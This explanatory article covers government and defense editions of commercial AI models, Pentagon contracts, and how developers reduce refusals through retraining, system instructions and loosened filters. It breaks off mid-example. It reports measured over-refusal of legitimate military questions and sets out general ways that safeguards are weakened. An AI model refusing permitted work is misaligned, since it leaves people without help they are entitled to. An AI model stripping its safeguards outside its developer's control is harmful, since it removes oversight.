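# Government and Defense Editions of Commercial AI Models

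## Background: model safeguards and government networks

Government editions of commercial AI models are versions of products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that AI companies sell to public bodies under separate terms, on separate hosting or with altered behavior. In the United States, most disputes about them center on one customer, the Pentagon, officially the Department of Defense and, since September 2025, also the Department of War.

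Pentagon staff use commercial models in two settings. One is GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by September 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). The other is the military's classified networks, which hold secret information and are not connected to the public internet. In May 2026 the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would deploy their AI on these networks. The two settings differ in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels, as Vincent noted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The difference matters because some safeguards are part of the commercial model itself, while others depend on the developer running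 it.

### From request to answer

A model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. For the public product, this file stays on machines that the developer or a partner cloud company operates. Users send requests to those machines over the internet, and several safeguards act on a request along the way.

The outermost safeguards apply to the people who use a model. Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do with its models. The developer may also check a customer's age or identity, refuse service in certain countries and close accounts. To enforce the policy, the developer relies on the contract and on its ability to detect breaches, because the policy can't block prohibited uses by itself.

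The next safeguard is system instructions, which the developer, or a business building on its model, places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. A bank might instruct the model to discuss only banking. An input classifier, a separate program that looks for requests of a given kind, then reads the user's message. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the classifier can stop the request before the main model answers, or flag it for review.

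If a request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it because of its training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer trains it further on examples of good and bad answers, including some that teach it to decline. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, not a list of banned topics that someone could edit, and the same request in different words may get a different response.

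An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it midway. The developer can later search its stored logs for patterns that are not visible in any single message. A customer who spreads the preparation of a cyberattack over dozens of harmless-looking requests may pass every earlier check but lose the account after this search.

### Limits in the weights and limits in the service

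Trained refusals are the only one of these layers stored entirely in the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes them, no matter who runs it. The model's habit of following system instructions is also in the weights, but a new operator writes its own instructions. That operator also decides who gets an account and keeps the logs. A developer can supply classifiers with the model, since both are software, but they only work if the new operator installs them, leaves them on and keeps them up to date.

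Refusals are built into a model's weights, so they can persist almost unchanged when a new operator runs the model and trains it further on military material. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 31 public models by EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. US Army veterans wrote the 221 test questions, which were realistic and common ones that an AI model might consider unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are openly downloadable, refused 97.0% of them. EdgeRunner had trained a copy of that model further for military work and ran it with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. That copy refused 96.7%. Training aimed at the refusals themselves, however, can reduce them.

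Some models also returned blank responses in the same tests, a sign of limits in the service. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the veterans' questions and gave a blank response to another 12.8%. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blanks to "runtime guardrails", meaning filters around the model, and count them separately because an operator can remove a filter much more easily than it can change trained behavior. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the empty replies because they could not see Anthropic's or the cloud host's systems.

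Contract terms can also change independently of a model's training, so neither can be safely inferred from the other. When OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, it accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public had, with its standard guardrails, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. The Pentagon had permission for uses that the model might still refuse. Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, had accepted the clause earlier and, according to Semafor, also removed some restrictions from the models themselves.

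### Impact levels and accreditation

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into impact levels defined by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's computing. Each level reflects the sensitivity of the data a service may hold and the harm that would follow if someone leaked that data, corrupted it or made it unavailable. The table follows the January 2025 edition of DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)*. *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, from the compliance vendor Knox Systems, also lists four levels but dates the current release to December 2025.

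| Level | Information | Who may share the cloud | How Pentagon users reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and other unclassified information whose exposure would do limited harm | Anyone, including the general public | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect | Mainly federal, state, local and tribal government and their contractors | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
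| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal bodies and contractors running systems for them | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal bodies and contractors running Secret systems for them | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |

The three main US classification levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the highest, Top Secret, is above this scale. DISA's guide stops at Secret and refers readers to the intelligence community for cloud services above that level. DoD also divides its networks this way. Its *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists separate data services for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret traffic.

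The Pentagon announced the May 2026 agreements for IL6 and "Impact Level 7," a level that does not appear in DISA's January 2025 guide. Press accounts differ on what IL7 covers, so statements that a model runs "at IL7" should be read with care. DW, the German broadcaster, described both levels as approved for information up to Secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) used that description for IL6 and gave IL7 a separate one.

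A commercial cloud service needs accreditation before anyone may use it for this data. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the central step as a management decision in which a senior official explicitly accepts the remaining risk of running a system, given an agreed set of controls. Accreditation is therefore not a general seal of quality, though the term is easily misread as one.

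The Pentagon authorizes commercial clouds in two steps. First, an independent assessor examines the service, and DISA grants it a provisional authorization at a particular impact level. Second, an official in the military organization that wants the service accepts the risk for that organization's data and use. The provisional authorization covers only that service, and DISA can revoke it if the provider falls out of compliance, though the agency calls this an extreme measure. An application that runs on another company's authorized cloud inherits that cloud's security controls but still needs its own authorization. This is usually the case for AI products on rented infrastructure.

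The War Department announced that ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, is accredited for controlled unclassified information at IL5. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official said that such a launch requires the Pentagon to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

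These checks concern the security of data and systems. The criteria in DISA's guide are confidentiality, integrity and availability. An IL5 or IL6 authorization does not show what a model will refuse, how accurate it is, or whether its classifiers are running.

### Unclassified clouds and classified networks

An IL5 cloud is restricted but still indirectly connected to the internet. DISA requires it to be physically separate from customers outside the federal government and its data to stay under US jurisdiction. Military users reach it over NIPRNet, which has its own monitored gateways to the internet. A company can run such a service from its own data centers.

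For IL6, the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to that level, in a facility approved for classified material. DISA describes the result as "a closed self-contained environment" that includes processing, storage and management, so the administrators' controls are inside it along with the data. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* adds, citing the Pentagon's requirements, that the environment connects only to SIPRNet. DISA still expects the equipment inside to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service.

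People often call such networks air-gapped. A glossary from CISA (2020), the federal cybersecurity agency, reproduces the official US definition, which is narrower than common usage. Two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control. SIPRNet connects many military sites, so a computer on it is hardly isolated, and any air gap is between SIPRNet and outside systems. If a model is behind an air gap, software updates have to be carried in by hand and usage reports carried out the same way.

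Some of the developer's safeguards weaken even where nothing is classified. At every impact level, data that Pentagon users place or create in a cloud service belongs to the Pentagon unless the contract provides otherwise, and DISA bars providers from mining it for purposes outside the contract. The provider owns its operating logs, including those on billing and malicious activity, but prompts and answers more naturally count as the Pentagon's data. DISA also requires that the Pentagon be able to encrypt stored data with keys that it alone controls. Whether the developer can review conversations for misuse, as it routinely does on the public product, therefore depends on what the parties have agreed.

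DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) divides responsibility for security according to the type of service. When the military buys a finished application, the provider secures everything from the hardware to the application, and the customer sets the policy for its use. When the military rents bare infrastructure, the provider is responsible for the physical machines, and the customer is responsible for the operating systems and applications. DISA wrote these rules for cloud computing in general, but they apply fairly directly to AI. A developer that delivers a finished chat service may still operate the classifiers and write the system instructions. If it delivers model weights for installation on machines that someone else operates, that operator takes over those tasks unless the contract leaves them with the developer.

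### Why the public product serves these users badly

The most basic obstacle to government use of a commercial model is the system it runs on, rather than the model's behavior. An analyst may not paste a Secret document into a public chatbot, because the chatbot runs on systems not approved for Secret data.

Even with suitable hosting, a commercial model would still carry training meant for the general public. Someone who asks a consumer chatbot to rank targets for a drone strike probably has no lawful reason to do so, but for a targeting officer the request may be an ordinary part of the job. The model has only the text of the request and cannot verify who sent it. The Intercept (2026) used this request as an example of what the guardrails on consumer ChatGPT reject, and reported that Pentagon paperwork concerning OpenAI called for "minimal refusal rates". Documents marked as classified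 cause a similar problem, because outside government such a document is likely to be a leak. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, the first improvement it listed was that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

How often refusals get in the way is less clear than either side suggests. On the veterans' questions, FitzGerald and colleagues recorded refusal rates from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. But the veterans had picked questions that a model was likely to refuse, and EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general models fall short. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 20 models on military questions, including some on rules of engagement, found that refusals were rare. The highest rate was 1.7%, and DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%. The choice of questions probably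 explains most of the difference between DeepSeek R1's two results. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to involve high-stakes matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. The models in both tests now have successors.

A large share of military work raises none of these difficulties. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most of it is unclassified paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. A standard model in an IL5 cloud may be good enough for that work. The difficulties are greatest in intelligence and operations, where much of the material is classified and the developer is likely to see the least of what its model does.

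Moving a model onto a classified network solves the data security problem, but it may separate the model from the safeguards the developer built around it. The model keeps its trained refusals, in whatever form the government edition has them. The usage policy still applies as contract terms, though the developer may have little means of checking compliance. System instructions, classifiers and log review continue only if someone inside the network runs them, which could be the developer's own cleared staff, a cloud company, a contractor such as Palantir or the military itself.

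## The government editions on offer

AI companies use the word "government" for two kinds of product. One is the ordinary commercial model on hosting that meets federal security rules. The other is a model whose behavior the developer has changed for government work, for example so that it declines fewer requests. A buyer can learn a good deal about the first kind from published tests of the public version, but less about the second. Product names rarely show which kind is on sale, and several developers sell both under one brand.

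### Ordinary models in secure clouds

ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, is the clearest case of separate hosting. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes it as a way for US agencies to run ChatGPT in their own accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It ran GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model. Most of its features came from ChatGPT Enterprise, the business edition, including shared conversations, file uploads and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that staff set up for specific tasks. OpenAI's normal usage policies applied.

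"We give the customers the container images," OpenAI's head of government sales, Felipe Millon, said of ChatGPT Gov at a briefing, according to GovCIO's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency with ChatGPT Gov*. A container image is a packaged program that a customer runs on its own machines. An agency can authorize the product faster because it runs inside a cloud that already has security controls. The package probably contains the chat application but not the model's weights, since OpenAI described ChatGPT Gov as running on top of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts the models. If so, an agency that "self-hosts" ChatGPT Gov controls its accounts and conversations but has no copy of the model.

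ChatGPT Gov has no single data grade. OpenAI said that self-hosting would help agencies meet requirements such as IL5 and FedRAMP High, the top level in the federal government's approval program for cloud services, but it did not claim either approval for the product itself. As of November 2026, OpenAI's government page still offered ChatGPT Gov but left it out of the table of approvals. The products it listed at IL5 were OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex, both hosted in Amazon's government cloud. A newer product, ChatGPT FedRAMP, had reached only the Moderate level.

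Google describes Gemini for Government in similar terms. Google Cloud (2025) announced it for GenAI.mil as a combination of Google's models, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) and a commercial cloud with FedRAMP High and IL5 authorization. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Pentagon staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day", and Google promised never to train its public models on the Pentagon's data. The War Department said in its launch notice that the product checks its answers against Google Search. This requires an internet connection, which classified networks lack.

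Later updates fit Google's description. In April 2026 the Pentagon added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash to the portal, according to Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google Cloud's most advanced commercial model at the time, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and other federal customers of Gemini for Government were to get it too.

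Semafor's report that Google removed some restrictions for the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with Google's phrase "the same advanced AI". The two accounts could both be accurate if Google runs the commercial model's weights with looser filters or different system instructions. Google's announcement covers security, data and productivity but not refusals or filters, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

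Anthropic has also sold its ordinary models to public bodies. Agencies could use Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's hosting before Claude Gov existed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. In July 2025 Anthropic still offered an accredited version of its business product, Claude for Enterprise, alongside Claude Gov.

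### Models with changed behavior

Claude Gov is the only one of these editions whose developer announced a change in refusals. Anthropic introduced it in June 2025 as a set of custom models built on feedback from government customers, and restricted it to US national security agencies working in classified settings, some of which were already using it. The company said the models refuse classified material less often, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more skilled in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

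Anthropic did not explain how it made these changes. New instructions or looser filters could reduce refusals, but they would do little to help a model understand a dialect better, so "custom" probably means further training and different weights. Anthropic said that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but it gave no results with the announcement. Models can behave differently in the same tests, so outsiders can learn little from this statement about how much Claude Gov differs from the public Claude.

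The announcement was also vague about classification levels, referring only to classified environments and "the highest level of U.S. national security". A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that it could operate at the Top Secret level. According to Anthropic, Claude Gov ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS) infrastructure, and Palantir had built Claude into military and intelligence work on classified networks.

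OpenAI and xAI have also offered custom models but have given far less detail about them. OpenAI for Government, launched in June 2025, covers all the company's public-sector work and is not a separate model (OpenAI, 2025). It included ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Enterprise and existing projects with NASA, the Treasury and the national laboratories. It also included "custom models for national security, offered on a limited basis". OpenAI did not specify what it would customize or which agencies would qualify.

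A month later xAI (2025) offered "custom models for national security and critical science applications" to specific customers. By December, xAI was promising a family of "government-optimized foundation models" for classified operations (*Supporting the DOW's mission with AI*, 2025). It did not specify whether this meant optimizing for speed, for knowledge of a subject or for fewer refusals.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), about its work on classified networks, OpenAI said that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also accused unnamed competitors of having "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work. OpenAI made this claim about its rivals while defending its own contract with the Pentagon, but the claim is consistent with Semafor's report about Google and xAI and, in a narrower sense, with what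 Anthropic announced about Claude Gov. OpenAI's assurance does not rule out smaller changes, because a model can keep its safety training and still refuse less often than the public version.

### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) called it "a custom version of ChatGPT", with safeguards in both the model and the platform around it. When ChatGPT Mil opened in August 2026, the Department of War described "a familiar commercial experience" that was "tailored to warfighter needs". A defense official told Nextgov that its builders had engineered it "to be separate from the commercial model". The official was explaining why sensitive data can't go into a commercial system, so the remark seems to be about hosting rather than behavior.

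Semafor also reported that the Pentagon received the public ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. The Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates" in its paperwork, but OpenAI may not have delivered them. On this evidence, ChatGPT Mil is probably an ordinary model in a secure cloud, initially limited to chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon named the underlying model in their announcements.

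The models are intended for routine work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that someone familiar with the product at OpenAI suggested using it for travel forms. An OpenAI official gave Nextgov other examples, such as reconciling supply and maintenance updates or planning disaster relief with civilian agencies. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat. OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat.

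Grok for Government has had several names. Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) reported its launch under that name, while xAI's own announcement now reads "xAI for Government". In August 2026 the Department of War called it "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". By then xAI had become part of SpaceX, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) noted.

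The July 2025 offer consisted mainly of xAI's commercial products. Federal, state and local bodies could buy Grok 4, then the company's most advanced model, along with its search and tool-using features, and engineers with security clearances would help install them. Federal agencies could order through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. xAI later promised the Pentagon a feed of real-time information from X, the social network. The Pentagon repeated that promise in December 2025 but did not list the feed among the features at the August 2026 launch, which were a choice of reasoning modes, lasting project workspaces and reusable "playbooks" for storing an office's working methods.

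If Grok for Government is largely the public Grok in a secure cloud, it may also share the public model's faults. Albon noted that an update had recently led Grok to make racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon award came within days of that episode. xAI did not mention the episode or any separate testing of the government product in its announcement.

The table lists OpenAI's custom models separately because they are a different offer from ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil. The last column gives the main points that the companies and the Pentagon left out of their announcements.

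| Edition | Difference from the public product | Who may use it | Data grade | Available since | Not in the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Changed behavior: fewer refusals of classified material, more skill with defense documents, languages and cyber data | US national security agencies in classified settings | Classified; up to Top Secret, according to an unnamed source | June 2025, earlier for some agencies | Training method, refusal rates, test results |
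| ChatGPT Gov | Separate hosting in the agency's own Azure cloud | US government agencies | Depends on the agency's own authorization | January 2025 | Which agencies run it, and at what grade |
| OpenAI's custom national security models | Custom, in ways OpenAI did not specify | Selected customers | Not given | On offer since June 2025 | Customers, changes, hosting |
| ChatGPT Mil | Separate hosting; standard guardrails, according to Semafor | Pentagon personnel | IL5 | August 31, 2026 | Model version, nature of the customization |
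| Grok for Government | Commercial Grok on separate hosting, with custom models for some customers; fewer restrictions for the Pentagon, according to Semafor | Federal, state and local bodies; Pentagon personnel through GenAI.mil | IL5 on GenAI.mil | July 2025; on GenAI.mil August 31, 2026 | Model version on GenAI.mil, any change in refusals |
| Gemini for Government | Separate hosting of the technology businesses use, according to Google; fewer restrictions for the Pentagon, according to Semafor | Federal agencies; Pentagon personnel through GenAI.mil | FedRAMP High and IL5 | On GenAI.mil December 9, 2025 | Filter settings, any change in refusals |

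### The 2025 awards and the opening of GenAI.mil

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, so the companies may receive less. OpenAI had announced what appears to be the same contract a month earlier, as a pilot program for health care administration, purchasing data and cyber defense.

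These awards paid for development work, not the finished editions. CDAO (2025) said the purpose was to build "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with some independence. Anthropic's award was a two-year agreement for prototypes, and the company planned to train some of them further on Pentagon data. Such prototypes could differ from both the public Claude and Claude Gov.

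Pentagon staff could already use commercial models in other ways. The same office mentioned an Army workspace run by Ask Sage, and models inside data-analysis platforms such as the military's Maven Smart System. Service members may therefore use a commercial model without opening a product with "Gov" or "Mil" in its name.

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Gemini for Government as its only product. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and people in at least one Army office wondered whether it was a cyberattack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who cited earlier reporting by the trade publication DefenseScoop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told every member of the department to log in to GenAI.mil and start using it.

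Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. The Pentagon planned to add Grok in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Work on the ChatGPT version began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected it to open in early July. Grok and ChatGPT both arrived on August 31. Claude was never added because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms.

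User numbers grew quickly even with a single supplier. The portal passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million by May 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of August, out of more than three million staff. These figures include everyone who has used the portal, even people who tried it once after Hegseth's order, so they measure its reach better than how much work the models do.

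### The classified agreements

Agreements for classified networks were separate. Until February 2026, Claude was the only one of these models available on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI's agreement to supply Grok, which a defense official confirmed to Axios that month, ended Claude's exclusivity, at least formally.

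OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27. It was separate from ChatGPT Mil, which handles only unclassified work. OpenAI said it would deliver its models through the cloud, operate the safeguards itself and send engineers with security clearances to help. A few days later it added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement.

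Google followed on April 27 by amending its existing Pentagon contract. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026) that the deal included access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Military users might therefore use Gemini through another program, under that program's name. Many other details remained unclear. Google researchers had protested against the deal.

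On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Oracle joined a few hours later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much the agreements were worth, so the list is better evidence of which companies had permission than of which models were in use.

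The eight companies on the list do not all offer a government edition of a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described them as a mix of open-source suppliers, developers of proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. He did not name the open-source suppliers, but NVIDIA and Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs, seem the most likely. The Pentagon does not need a special edition of a model with openly published weights, because it can download a copy and alter it without the developer's help.

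Michael justified the longer list by saying that relying on one partner, meaning Anthropic, had been "irresponsible". Anthropic is still not part of the Pentagon's new agreements. A federal judge ruled in its favor in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld its exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

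OpenAI has since cut its prices for government customers outside the Pentagon. By November 2026 it was offering federal, state, local and tribal governments ChatGPT without the usual monthly fee of $15 per user, and with half off the cost of usage for those that qualify. The offer covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the same edition that OpenAI sells to businesses, and federal agencies buy it through the GSA.

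## How a model's refusals are changed for government users

A developer that wants a government edition to refuse less can train the model further, change the system instructions that accompany each request, or loosen the filters around the model. These methods differ in cost, in who can undo them, and in how well a developer can confine them to one subject. All of them look much the same to a user, who gets answers to requests that the public product would decline.

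### Further training

The developer trains a finished model further on example requests paired with suitable answers, adjusting its weights so that it is more likely to answer similar requests in the same way. To reduce refusals to work with classified material, for instance, a developer could use imitation intelligence reports marked "Secret", each paired with a useful summary.

Further training is the most expensive method. The developer needs computing time, examples from people who know the work, and new testing, since training for one task can change how a model handles others. The developer must also repeat much of this work for each new model, so a government edition may fall behind the public one.

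Only someone with access to the model's weights can reverse a change that training made to its refusals. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but an agency that uses the model through a cloud service can only ask the developer to do so. The developer can also limit the training examples to one subject, though refusals on other subjects may still change.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI left room for training that changes refusals. All four mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies could also receive the Pentagon's own benchmark datasets (collections of test questions), which a developer could use to measure refusals on realistic military tasks before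 and after training.

### System instructions

System instructions take much less work, because the developer only has to write them. The developer might write that the users are logistics officers and that questions about storing ammunition are part of their job.

The main attraction of system instructions is precision. In *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions*, Ahmed and Iyer (2025), two product managers at Google Cloud, point out that a customer can name particular topics, specify exceptions and revise the wording when it has unintended effects. For example, if "avoid dangerous content" makes a model too cautious, the customer can replace it with a narrower instruction about violent content. They also warn that users may get around instructions with cleverly worded requests, that the model may become overcautious on borderline topics, and that complicated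 instructions can make its answers worse.

Whoever writes a model's instructions can reverse them in minutes, so a developer that uses them to restrict the model depends on any contractor running it not to change the instructions.

Training also limits what instructions can achieve. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports an attempt to make an open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 27B, refuse more supportively when people are in distress. Written instructions improved the original model's refusals, but after training on the new behavior, the model responded in nearly the same way whichever instructions it received. A model with firmly trained refusals might similarly keep refusing a topic that its government instructions permit.

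### Filter thresholds

A filter scores text for a type of harm and blocks it if the score reaches a set threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists four categories that customers can adjust for Gemini: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filter estimates how likely an answer is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and grades both from negligible to high. Customers choose whether to block answers graded low or above, medium or above, or only high. They can also turn the filter off, which is the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google's *Safety settings* attributes this default to the model's "inherent safety", so Google evidently relies mostly on training for protection.

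Customers cannot adjust two other filters. One blocks child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content in both requests and answers. The other blocks answers that might expose sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers or national IDs, according to *Understand and configure safety settings* from Firebase, Google's app-building platform.

Changing a threshold takes almost no effort, and whoever controls the setting can reverse the change immediately. But the method is imprecise, because one filter can cover many subjects. The "dangerous content" filter covers anything that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities, so a customer that switches it off to get answers about explosives also switches it off for poisons.

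Loosening a filter also doesn't change the refusals a model learned in training. Google Cloud says its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior". When FitzGerald and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the Army veterans' questions, it refused 60.3% of them and returned a blank response, which usually indicates a filter, to only 0.5%. Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6% and returned no blank responses. If the testers left Google's filters at their defaults, as seems likely, nearly all of these refusals came from the models' training, and looser filters would hardly have reduced them.

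### Claude Gov, Gemini and Grok

Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov refuses less with classified information does not establish that it refuses fewer dangerous requests. A model could stop treating a "Secret" marking as a reason to refuse and still decline to help design a nerve agent, even if the request came with a classified report on the subject. Anthropic has not said whether Claude Gov behaves this way. In a later court complaint against the government, Anthropic wrote that it had "developed Claude models that help the Department to protect national security". This wording is consistent with Claude Gov having its own weights, but it gives no further information about refusals.

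For Gemini, the evidence is a clause in the April 2026 amendment to Google's Pentagon contract. 9to5Google, following a report in The Information, wrote that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". The quoted words may be The Information's rather than the contract's. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had tried to prevent the deal, described the same commitment in a public post. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasted the clause with OpenAI's position that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

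Lawyers could read this clause narrowly, but Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, reads it broadly and thinks Google must remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He saw no such language in OpenAI's contract, but said that OpenAI had published less of its terms and that other passages might undermine its assurances.

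If "safety settings" means only the four adjustable filters, the clause probably gives the Pentagon little. Bloomberg reported that the deal includes API access, and according to Google's public documentation, ordinary API customers can already switch off those filters without Google's help. The clause would matter more if it covered the fixed filters, because the one for personal data could easily interfere with intelligence work, which routinely involves account and identity numbers. It would matter most if it covered trained refusals, because Google would then have to retrain the model. Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has asked for any adjustment.

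Semafor reported that xAI had removed some of Grok's restrictions for the Pentagon, but the report does not specify which ones. xAI has published no refusal figures for its government product.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The evidence about OpenAI comes from contract papers that the Pentagon released in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. That version defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The definition appears in a list of what OpenAI was to deliver, under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The paperwork does not specify how low "minimal" is or which requests the models should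 stop refusing.

OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the version with the definition was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed contract.

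Hours later, after The Intercept also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full account but stopped replying. Days after the first retraction, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

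OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's statement is narrower because, unlike Evans's, it would still be true if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase in early February and replaced it later.

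The next version of the contract, dated February 27, extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. OpenAI apparently still had to deliver something under that name, but outsiders can't see how the contract now defines it. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the full agreement.

Both sides' accounts imply that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, but it remains unproven whether OpenAI agreed to supply them. The February 6 signature does not prove that it did, because OpenAI could have signed a version of P00003 from which the phrase had already been removed. Still, the government released the document in response to a request that excluded drafts, and its lawyer at first vouched for it. Only the executed text could settle the question. The Intercept discloses in its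 coverage that it has a separate legal dispute with OpenAI over copyright.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase was "likely referring to little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is possible, but the phrase could also describe a model that refuses only forbidden requests. If nearly all requests from military staff are legitimate, that model would also have a very low refusal rate. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its published red lines, so by the company's account some refusals remain.

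### What an overall refusal rate hides

In this invented example, military staff send a model 1,000 requests, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 are forbidden. The developer tries three settings.

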